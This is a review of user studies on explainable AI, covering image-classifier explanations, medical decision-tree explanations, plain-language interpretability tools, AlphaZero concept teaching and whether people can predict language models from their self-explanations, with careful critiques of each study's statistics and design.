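- ProtoPNet compares regions of the picture with prototypes, which are fragments of training pictures that it treats as typical of a species.
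- ProtoTree asks a series of questions about whether a given prototype is present, and each answer leads to the next question.

| Birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right species, classifier right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
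| Chose the right species, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Identified the classifier's choice, classifier right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Identified the classifier's choice, classifier wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

Across the studies, including two with everyday objects, people found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. With Grad-CAM, they believed correct predictions about birds only five percentage points more often than wrong ones, but the gap was 16 points for everyday objects. With BagNet, the gap was 18 points for birds and 2 for everyday objects.

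Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. But the agreement task had no group without explanations, and people might have believed 60% of the model's mistakes anyway because they assume a computer is usually right. The results show that the explanations did little to expose errors, but not that they caused the trust.

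When the classifier was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its choice more than half the time but identified the right species no more often than chance. The heatmaps apparently helped them predict the classifier's choice but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was correct. BagNet always picks the species with the strongest heatmap, so its heatmaps fully determine its choice. People still identified that choice only 50% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked much alike.

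### When the classifier and the person see different similarities

A prototype explains a prediction only if the person can see the resemblance that the classifier found. People's similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's (correlation 0.06) and had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

Participants understood how a decision tree works, and answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly. With ProtoTree, however, they chose the right species only 34% of the time. ProtoTree's explanations depended on judgements of similarity that participants didn't share.

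Kim and colleagues also made the task much easier than using the real model. ProtoTree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer. This overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants judged only the last two steps. Colin and colleagues object to such simplifications because complexity is part of what makes an explanation good or bad, and removing it makes comparisons unfair. By that reasoning, ProtoTree's result seems even worse, since people did poorly with the simplified version.

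Newer prototypes may be easier to recognise. In *DisParQ* (2026), three groups of 40 people rated sets of image fragments, with each set representing one prototype. They rated the fragments from the new method as more consistent than those from two earlier methods (p < 0.001 for both). But people can find a set of fragments consistent without being able to tell where the classifier would find a match in a new picture.

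### Confidence in the explanations

Participants in HIVE rated their understanding of the method on a five-point scale three times. The average was 3.7 after they read about it, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after they saw their scores. As in the loan study on the illusion of explanatory depth, ratings fell only after participants saw their scores. Several people said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better. The final average was still midway between "fair" and "good".

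Participants also valued the explanations, even though these had hardly helped them recognise wrong predictions. To give up explanations, they wanted a model that was on average 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### A classifier with faithful explanations

In 2026, *Keeping Parts Honest* repeated both HIVE tasks on bird images with 33 people and newer classifiers. Its own model, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into parts and calculates the evidence from each part without using the rest of the picture. When the researchers blanked out a part, the evidence IsoPartFormer attributed to that part fell by 97%. In earlier models it fell by only 5% to 25%, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the picture.

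| | Grad-CAM | ProtoViT | PDiscoFormer | IsoPartFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right species out of four | 40.4% | 39.4% | 25.3% | 43.4% |
| Chose the same species as the classifier | 38.4% | 46.5% | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 42.9% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| Average accuracy on right and wrong predictions | 64.6% | 54.7% | 50.8% | 53.4% |

People matched the classifier's choice most often with IsoPartFormer. By a rough calculation, its 13-point lead over Grad-CAM is just under two standard errors, so it may be real. People's accuracy at choosing the right species did not differ significantly between IsoPartFormer and either Grad-CAM (p = 0.81) or ProtoViT (p = 0.65).

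Its guaranteed fidelity did not help people judge whether a prediction was correct. Their accuracy was 53.4%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 63%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Grad-CAM did best on this task, although it had been one of the weakest methods for judging birds in the original HIVE study. With only three pictures per person for each method and task, these rankings could easily change in the larger study the researchers are now running.

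## Patients, chess grandmasters and language-model internals: explanations in unfamiliar vocabulary

The bird studies could show people pictures and hide the species names, but an explanation of a medical model usually needs words such as "triglyceride", which a lay reader may not know. Schwalbe and Finzel, drawing on *Explaining Explanations* by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), write that asking people whether something made sense can reveal unsuitable vocabulary. Gilpin and colleagues require an interpretable description to be simple enough to understand and to use "a vocabulary that is meaningful to the user". They contrast this with completeness, by which they mean accuracy that lets people anticipate the system in more situations. For example, a printout of every operation in a neural network is perfectly complete, but almost nobody could use it.

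A low score on a simulation test doesn't reveal what went wrong. Suppose the bank tells applicants that it approves anyone with "a debt-to-income ratio below 0.33", and they then predict its decisions badly. They may not know the term. They may know every word and still misread the sentence. Or the rule may be a poor description of the model, in which case better wording won't help. A researcher can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

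| Comparison | Result that points to vocabulary | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same explanation in everyday words | Scores rise | The new wording may drop a condition or add a hint |
| The same explanation with a glossary | Scores rise | Looking up definitions takes time, as with the aliens' "windy" |
| Novices and experts | The explanation helps experts more | Experts also know the subject, and may predict well without help |
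| Teaching the term first | Scores rise more than after a lesson on an unrelated term | People may not have learned the term, so the lesson needs a quiz |

Experts start ahead, so comparing them with novices requires a no-explanation baseline for each group. If the explanation raises loan officers' accuracy from 65% to 80% but applicants' only from 55% to 58%, the rule evidently contains useful information that the applicants can't extract. If everyday wording then raises the applicants to 70%, vocabulary was most of the problem. If the original explanation helps neither group, the problem is more likely the rule itself.

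Medical studies rarely allow such a comparison. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 75 studies that mainly used people with formal medical knowledge and seven that didn't. Only three looked at people who had experienced the condition in question. Most studies described what their participants knew about the subject without testing that knowledge.

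### Heart-disease risk for lay readers

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, gave lay readers medical explanations. They trained small decision trees to predict from health records who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years, and a program turned the trees into English. A local explanation gave the one rule that applied to a patient. A global explanation listed every rule that leads to "high risk" and then identified the one that applied.

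The local explanation for a patient called Mr Bender was roughly that he has a high risk because his body mass index isn't healthy and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even if he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high.

The researchers analysed the answers of 49 people recruited online. Four-fifths were 30 or younger, and 61% had a first language other than English. For each of five patients, participants read a medical record and ticked which of 11 facts, such as smoking or blood pressure, they thought would influence the AI's prediction. Then they saw the prediction with an explanation and ticked the facts again. Each person saw an easy and a hard version of both kinds of explanation, plus a bulleted list of influential facts from a popular method called SHAP.

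If d is the number of boxes on which two sets of ticks differ, the two scores are

change in mental model = d(before, after) / 11

error in understanding = d(after, correct) / 11.

Someone who ticks everything correctly except smoking and cholesterol has an error of 2/11 = 0.18. The first score counts any change, so abandoning a correct belief raises it as much as correcting a mistake.

Participants also rated two statements: that the explanation helped them completely understand the prediction, and that they understood how the model would behave for another patient. All the figures below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

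| | SHAP list | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Completely understand" this prediction | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Understand behaviour for another patient | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Change in mental model | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Error in understanding | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The hard global explanation had the highest rating for understanding and the highest error. People got 3.3 of the 11 boxes wrong with it, compared with 0.8 for the easy local one. Overall, errors differed significantly between local and global explanations (p ≤ 0.001), but ratings of understanding didn't (p = 0.44). The second statement is about predicting new cases, which the study never asked anyone to do.

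Sivaprasad and colleagues found that cholesterol caused most of the errors, and suggest that participants were inattentive or didn't know the medical terms. Their counts of wrong boxes allow a rough check. People made 374 errors on the four explanations taken from trees. The four boxes for blood fats (cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, triglycerides and a cholesterol ratio) account for 52% of these errors, but another 33% concern smoking and gender, which are familiar words.

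With the easy global explanation, 37 of the 49 people failed to tick HDL cholesterol. Confusion between kinds of cholesterol doesn't explain most of these omissions. Only 14 ticks went to the wrong cholesterol boxes, so at least 23 of the 37 left HDL out without ticking another kind instead.

The researchers also suspect that the phrase "even if" caused errors. In the hard explanations, about half or more of the participants left out the facts it introduced. That seems reasonable, since saying that Mr Bender is at high risk even if he doesn't smoke heavily makes smoking sound irrelevant to his case. But the researchers counted the empty box as an error because the tree had checked whether he smoked.

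The scoring may also have penalised correct answers about the global explanations. Participants had to tick the facts that influenced the prediction for this patient, but the answer key contained every fact in the tree. HDL cholesterol appears in the global explanation for Mr Bender, but only in a rule that doesn't apply to him. A participant who understood the list and ticked only the facts in Mr Bender's rule would lose a point for HDL. Some of the gap between local and global explanations could therefore come from the answer key.

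The researchers could have separated these causes by showing the same rules in four versions, with or without a glossary and with "even if" or a plain "and". They ran only the version with medical terms and "even if". They also concede that their participants don't represent patients, since most were far too young to be at risk. An older patient may know "HDL" from blood tests.

Adding doctors would help, though they know more than the vocabulary. The HDL rule in Mr Bender's explanation treats a high level as a sign of danger, while doctors usually consider it a good sign. A doctor might therefore have trouble with a rule that a layperson accepts without question.

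### Language-model components in plain language

Medical terms at least have settled definitions that a glossary can supply. Much of the vocabulary for the inside of a language model is only a few years old, and few people outside the field know any of it. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that puts such analyses into ordinary English or German. It examines OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways:

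- An attribution heatmap shows how strongly each piece of the prompt influenced each piece of the output.
- A function-vector page compares OLMo's internal activity on a prompt with its average activity on various kinds of task, such as translating a word or naming a capital. It plots the result as points in three dimensions.
- A circuit page draws a graph of features, which are patterns that a smaller network has picked out of OLMo's internal activity, and of how they influence one another on the way to the output.

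A second AI model, which can read images, writes the explanation from each chart and a summary of the data. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it writes that early layers process grammar and country-related terms and late layers add geographical knowledge.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Students classed as experts on language models got 100% of the questions right, the intermediate group 98%, and the novices 95%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers to comprehension.

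This is weak evidence that prior knowledge doesn't matter. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so a strong relationship is still possible. The average novice also missed only about half a question out of nine, which left experts little room to do better. The explanations may have made everything clear, or the questions may have been easy. A group that saw the charts without the text would have helped to settle this, but the study reports none.

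The participants also often relied on the facilitator for context, so some of them had help with unfamiliar terms. Even the novices were studying computer science. A policymaker, one of the readers Eidt and Feldhus hope to reach, might do much worse.

The ratings were more informative here than the near-perfect test scores, which did not reveal any difficulties. Students gave the heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use and the three-dimensional plot a 5 for clarity. In interviews, many said that the main circuit graph overwhelmed them.

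Plain-language explanations also have to remain true to the analysis. ELIA's explanation model splits its own text into separate claims. The system checks the numerical claims directly against the data, and the model judges whether the vaguer ones are plausible. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of explanation. One claim about OLMo's early layers passed on the grounds that it agreed with a "well-established general principle" about such layers. That kind of check would also approve a familiar-sounding claim about a layer that did something else.

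### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

ELIA uses familiar words to describe what a model does. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught with examples instead of words. AlphaZero is a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched it for ideas that human players lack.

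When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity at some point in the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ its activity at the same depth in a worse one. Both are long lists of numbers. The method looks for a third list, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, as in the apartment formula. The list v therefore works as a score that is higher along the line AlphaZero prefers, and the researchers treat each such list as a concept.

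Many of these concepts are useless or already known, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

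The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The concepts were different for each grandmaster and were presented without names. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so this was a forward simulation test of a system that plays better than the people being tested.

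| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the evidence for a gain overwhelming. But if that figure measures variation between concepts, it must be wrong, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this split of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still fairly strong evidence. A sign test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives p = 0.11 for eight rises against two falls.

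The researchers call the result a proof of concept because the sample was small. Everyone also received the same kind of lesson, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster may start looking for surprising moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less prone to it, since they look for unusual ideas anyway.

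The human study lacked a control that the researchers used when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. Some copies studied examples of the concept and others studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first group improved more, even on random positions, so examples of a concept can evidently teach something more general too. A group of strong players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would show how much of the human gain was specific to the concepts.

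One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance left a small weakness near the enemy king, which made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. On puzzles from this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

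Chess players already have terms for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen, but they had none for this way of combining the two, and the researchers found it hard to supply one. The researchers describe another concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would hardly help anyone find the move. The grandmasters apparently learned something from the examples that they could not have learned from this description. An amateur would probably learn less from the examples, because they would first have to learn the ideas that the grandmasters were recombining.

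### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for such ideas because humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. Researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Unlike a new word, this name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they would call sentiment, and to overlook the cases where it doesn't.

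A word is also short and can combine with others. If people used a description in place of "house", they couldn't easily form "houseboat". Words that catch on tend to have a useful level of detail, since people drop those too specific to reuse or too vague to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations of AI need the same middle level, between a full account of the calculations and a record of the outputs.

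The researchers demonstrate the idea by adding a word to Gemma, a language model from Google. Gemma wrote several answers to each of many requests and scored them for quality. The researchers then trained the new word so that asking for a "good" answer in this new sense favours the ones Gemma had scored highly. They changed only the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, so Gemma behaves as before whenever the word is absent. When asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones.

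The example outputs hint at what the word means to Gemma. An extremely good tiramisu recipe is effusive, and an extremely "not good" response refuses to give a recipe. But the experiment tests whether Gemma can use the word, and it includes no user study. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. To test people's understanding, researchers could show them some answers that Gemma rates as good, ask them to pick out others, and see whether they do better with the new word than with a plain-English description.

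Hewitt and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the gap between models' concepts and ours will close by itself as models get larger. They reply that a machine with superhuman abilities is likely to widen it. The second is that we don't need new words because a long description in existing ones can convey any new idea. They grant that this may always be possible but consider such descriptions too cumbersome for regular use.

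Chess offers some support for translating into familiar terms. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately detect many human chess concepts in the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues' own measurements also suggest a large overlap. In one of the layers they searched, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, and positions from human games along 7,857, or 5% fewer. But the number of directions is a rough measure of the number of concepts, and a few missing concepts could matter a great deal.

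Familiar terms may fit some parts of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. If a concept is present in half of the positions, guessing would also be 50% accurate. An explanation of the deeper layers in ordinary chess terms might therefore be easy to read but largely wrong.

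Translation can also blur distinctions. For the prompt about France, ELIA labels features in different layers "country-related terms", "country-related phrases" and "country names". These features may do quite different things, but a reader can hardly tell them apart by their labels.

Translating an explanation into familiar terms keeps it easy to understand but may make it less faithful, as with the bank's short rule. A new word can be more faithful but is harder to apply at first, like the bank's page of conditions. If the familiar term has the short rule's figures (80% fidelity, applied correctly 95% of the time) and the new word has the page's 95% fidelity, the new word does better only once people apply it correctly more than 80% of the time, which takes practice.

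Learning a new word could be worthwhile for a chess professional or an engineer who checks the same model every day, but a patient who will read one explanation of one risk score has little reason to do so. Hewitt and colleagues also suggest a compromise: keep the familiar word and mark it with a small letter M for "machine", as in "sentiment_M". Readers could then tell roughly what the concept is about, and that the model's version may differ from the usual meaning. The heart-disease study gives some reason to doubt that they would notice the letter, since many readers in that study overlooked whole words.

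## Language models that explain themselves: can people predict the next answer?

A language model can explain its answers in everyday words, so vocabulary is less of an obstacle than it was for readers of the heart-disease rules. But the explanation is itself output, so unlike a decision tree, which follows its printed rules, the model can explain one answer with a rule and then break that rule in the next.

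Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, designed a test for this problem. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that BLTs contain bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, but it gave readers a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

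### Precision and generality

In this version of counterfactual simulation, the changed input is a related follow-up question. The reader first decides whether the explanation settles the follow-up, meaning that it implies an answer. If it does, the reader infers that answer, and the researcher compares it with the model's. Chen and colleagues define two scores:

precision = inferences that match the model's answer / follow-ups the explanation settles

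generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-ups the explanation settles.

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The follow-ups are "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?", "Can owls fly?" and "Do eagles eat fish?". From the explanation, a reader predicts that the model will answer yes to the first three, but can't predict its answer to the fourth. If the model answers no for penguins and yes for sparrows and owls, two of the three predictions are right, so precision is 2/3. The model is correct about penguins, but precision only measures whether its answers fit its explanation, so it would have been 100% if the model had wrongly answered yes.

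One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Penguins fly" and "sparrows fly" share one word out of three, as do the other pairs, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The narrower explanation that birds of prey can fly would let people answer questions about hawks, owls and falcons, and would also score 0.67. Differently worded questions therefore raise the score, whether or not the explanation applies to more cases. The researchers also used two other measures of similarity. Average generality on their yes-or-no questions was 0.66 by shared words but 0.30 by one of the others, which compares numerical representations of whole sentences.

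### How often the inferences were right

The yes-or-no questions came from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that take several facts to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Workers on Mechanical Turk qualified by getting at least 9 of 11 practice questions right, and three of them judged each follow-up. They had to accept the explanation even if it was wrong, and use their own knowledge only to fill its gaps. For example, given the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks", they would infer that pigs can use chopsticks, because they know that pigs are omnivores. If the model doesn't treat pigs as omnivores, it could answer no without contradicting itself, but its precision would still fall.

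These instructions bring precision close to fidelity. The workers were told to apply the explanation exactly, so their errors mostly reflect the explanation. They still disagreed fairly often about what an explanation implied, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For example, some workers thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, while others pointed out that it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

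The models tested are now outdated. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 77%, and GPT-4 had 81% to 84%, depending on whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer (a "chain of thought") or justified the answer afterwards (a "post-hoc" explanation). Neither order was clearly better. As a check, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also had people explain their own answers and then answer follow-ups. Their precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions.

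There was no baseline without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. They also leave out the 41% of follow-ups that the explanations did not settle. If readers had guessed on those and got half right, their overall accuracy with GPT-4 would have been about 69%.

People also rated how plausible each explanation seemed, based on its factual correctness and logical coherence. Across the four explanations for each question, the correlation between plausibility and precision averaged 0.01. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39, so noise in those ratings can't fully explain the missing relationship, but noise in the precision scores might. Each explanation had ten follow-ups, of which about six counted, so if its true precision was 80%, its measured precision had a standard error of 16 points. The 2023 version of the paper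 rules out noise in both measures as the cause, while the 2024 version makes the safer claim of ruling it out only for plausibility.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise. The BLT answer shows how that could happen, since a rater who checked its facts and logic would find little to object to.

### Longer answers

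People can easily predict a yes-or-no answer, but they can't predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore divided each explanation into small units and checked each one separately. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, its summary should mention the ceremony. Precision is the share of units that appear in the new output. If four of an explanation's five units appear, precision is 0.8.

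GPT-4 Turbo, which has also been superseded, summarised news articles and gave medical suggestions. Two groups of three students checked the units, which required no special knowledge of the subject.

| | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News, reasoning before the answer | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News, justification afterwards | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical, reasoning before the answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
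| Medical, justification afterwards | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The researchers conclude that explanations work better for tasks based on skill than for tasks based on knowledge. Part of the gap in generality comes from their instructions. They told the model to explain its summaries in abstract terms, without revealing the topic, and to explain its medical advice through the details of the case. The precision scores for news probably make the explanations look better than they are, because most readers would expect a summary to mention the key event anyway.

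The medical scores have their own problems. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations into units, correctly for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed a suspected cause, "possible heat-induced asthma", as a symptom. The researchers scored precision only on new medical questions that contained every patient detail in the explanation, and 52 of the 90 did. For news, 74 of 76 articles passed the equivalent check.

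Medical advice may also be hard to predict for good reasons. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model should tell them to stop, even if its first explanation was accurate.

The students in this study looked at the new output and ticked the units they found in it, without predicting anything. The scores therefore measure whether the output matched the model's explanation, not whether a reader would have correctly anticipated it.

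### Much more confidence, hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth asked people for actual predictions and included the baseline that Chen and colleagues had left out. Their 28 volunteers were students. Most used language models frequently, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. They saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's yes-or-no answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation shown. Each time, they had to choose yes or no, and they also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons.

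Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four each changed the question in a particular way. The last column gives the share of follow-ups on which a model's answer differed from its original answer, measured in a separate check on the wider question set.

| Follow-up | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Model's answer changed |
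|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| Reverses an assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president instead…") | 36% | 40% | 53% |
| Adds relevant facts ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…") | 76% | 82% | 35% |
| Replaces a key term ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% | 40% |
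| Strengthens or weakens a word ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% | 40% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, or from just above "moderately confident" to between "confident" and "very confident" on the labels participants saw. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, and people were still wrong more than a third of the time.

The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. With 700 answers in each phase, an accuracy near 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 700), or 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent sets of 700 answers has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is roughly −3 to +7 points.

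But the answers are not independent. Predicting the same follow-ups twice makes the comparison more precise, while having many answers per person and seven follow-ups per question makes it less precise. It would help to know how many predictions changed. The net gain is 14 correct answers out of 700. If 100 predictions changed, 57 for the better and 43 for the worse, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

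The real number of answers may also be smaller. Hong and Roth report 100 questions for each kind of follow-up, but 13 of the 14 accuracies in the table are even percentages, as they would be if each phase had only 50 answers per kind. That would make 350 answers in each phase and widen the interval to about −5 to +9.

Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". But the improvement wasn't consistent for humans. Their accuracy rose for five kinds of follow-up, stayed the same for one and fell for another, and the overall gain could be due to chance. In the body of the paper, Hong and Roth more accurately describe "modest and uneven improvements", though even a modest improvement is uncertain.

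The rise in confidence is much too large to dismiss this way, but some of it may come from people answering the same questions twice, as in Hase and Bansal's design. Hong and Roth also don't report whether people were more confident when they were right, as people in the bird study were. If so, a user could still rely on the predictions they felt most confident about.

The LLM judges, language models that made the same predictions, improved far more than people did, by about 30 points on average for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. But the judges could decline to answer, which counted as an error, while people had to guess. Much of the judges' gain came from declining less often once they had an explanation.

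The judges also predicted differently from people. The weaker judge gave the same yes or no answer as the participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger judge agreed with participants 57% of the time both with and without explanations, averaged across the kinds of follow-up. Two random guessers who each answer yes half the time would agree 50% of the time. On follow-ups that reverse an assumption, the weaker judge agreed with people only 30% of the time when both had the explanation.

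### A criterion to apply, or a persuasive detail

Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it gives a criterion that applies to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned the National School Lunch Program, which provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant used this to infer how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up about whether American students are guaranteed lunch at school.

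In another case, an explanation compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and abandoned an initial prediction that was correct. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that persuades without informing, because the detail was plausible but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

Some explanations didn't cover what changed in the follow-up question. One explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up altered a condition, and the participant was unsure whether the answer still held.

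The example on the study's instruction screen shows why such changes are hard. GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley because they have the wrong shape and weight, they serve a different purpose, and the game would damage them. The follow-up question is what would happen if someone modified the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight. This removes the first objection but leaves the other two. To predict the answer, a reader has to know whether those two are enough for a no, and the explanation doesn't rank the objections. Hase and Bansal's students had the same problem with the "bittersweet" film.

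Hong and Roth chose these cases to illustrate their results and don't report how common each kind was. The instructions also encouraged participants to quote the explanation and gave example answers that quoted it, so a participant who did this may have reached the same prediction without the explanation.

### Who chooses the follow-up questions

How helpful explanations appear can depend on the follow-ups. If Hong and Roth had used only the three sets of follow-ups that language models wrote freely, average accuracy would have been 53% both with and without explanations. With only the other four sets, explanations would have raised it from 67.5% to 71.5%. Some of this contrast may be chance, but the sets differ greatly in difficulty. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of the answers correctly when the follow-up changed "all" to "some", which left little room for improvement, but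 they did worse than chance when it reversed an assumption.

Explanations may have failed to help with the freely written sets partly because of how Hong and Roth produced those sets. The model writing the follow-ups apparently saw the original question and the yes-or-no answer, but not the explanation. Chen and colleagues showed their question writer the whole explanation and asked for follow-ups whose answers it could confidently guess. Such questions are more likely to concern something the explanation covers. They suit a test of whether a model keeps to its stated reasons, but they are less informative about the questions a user will go on to ask.

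Generality also depends on who or what writes the follow-up questions. When Chen and colleagues used a program that edits questions without using the explanation, generality measured by shared words fell from 0.66 to 0.34, although the explanations were the same. They acknowledge that their scores depend on which follow-ups they generate, and recommend that users and developers decide which ones matter to them. A hospital, for example, could draw follow-ups from its own patient records. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who used language models as the predictors, took their follow-ups from existing datasets instead of having a model write them.

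### Why a useful explanation may still misreport the reasoning

An explanation can help people predict a model's answer to a follow-up question without describing how the model reached its first answer. The lunch programme is a fact about the world. Someone who learns about it, whether from the model's explanation or from an encyclopedia, can more easily work out the true answer to a follow-up question, and a good model will often give that answer.

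Researchers can test for this by swapping explanations between models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did so with a language model as the predictor. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points for those of other models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model the reasoning came from. The remainder may be specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations help more than another model's, but neither study had human readers.

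The choice of follow-up questions also matters here. On a poster about their study, Chen and colleagues imagine a model that rejects a female job applicant and gives her limited programming skills as the reason. Suppose the model rejects women with limited skills but accepts men with the same skills. If all the follow-ups are about other women, people who rely on the explanation will predict every answer correctly. Only a question about a man would show that the explanation left out gender.

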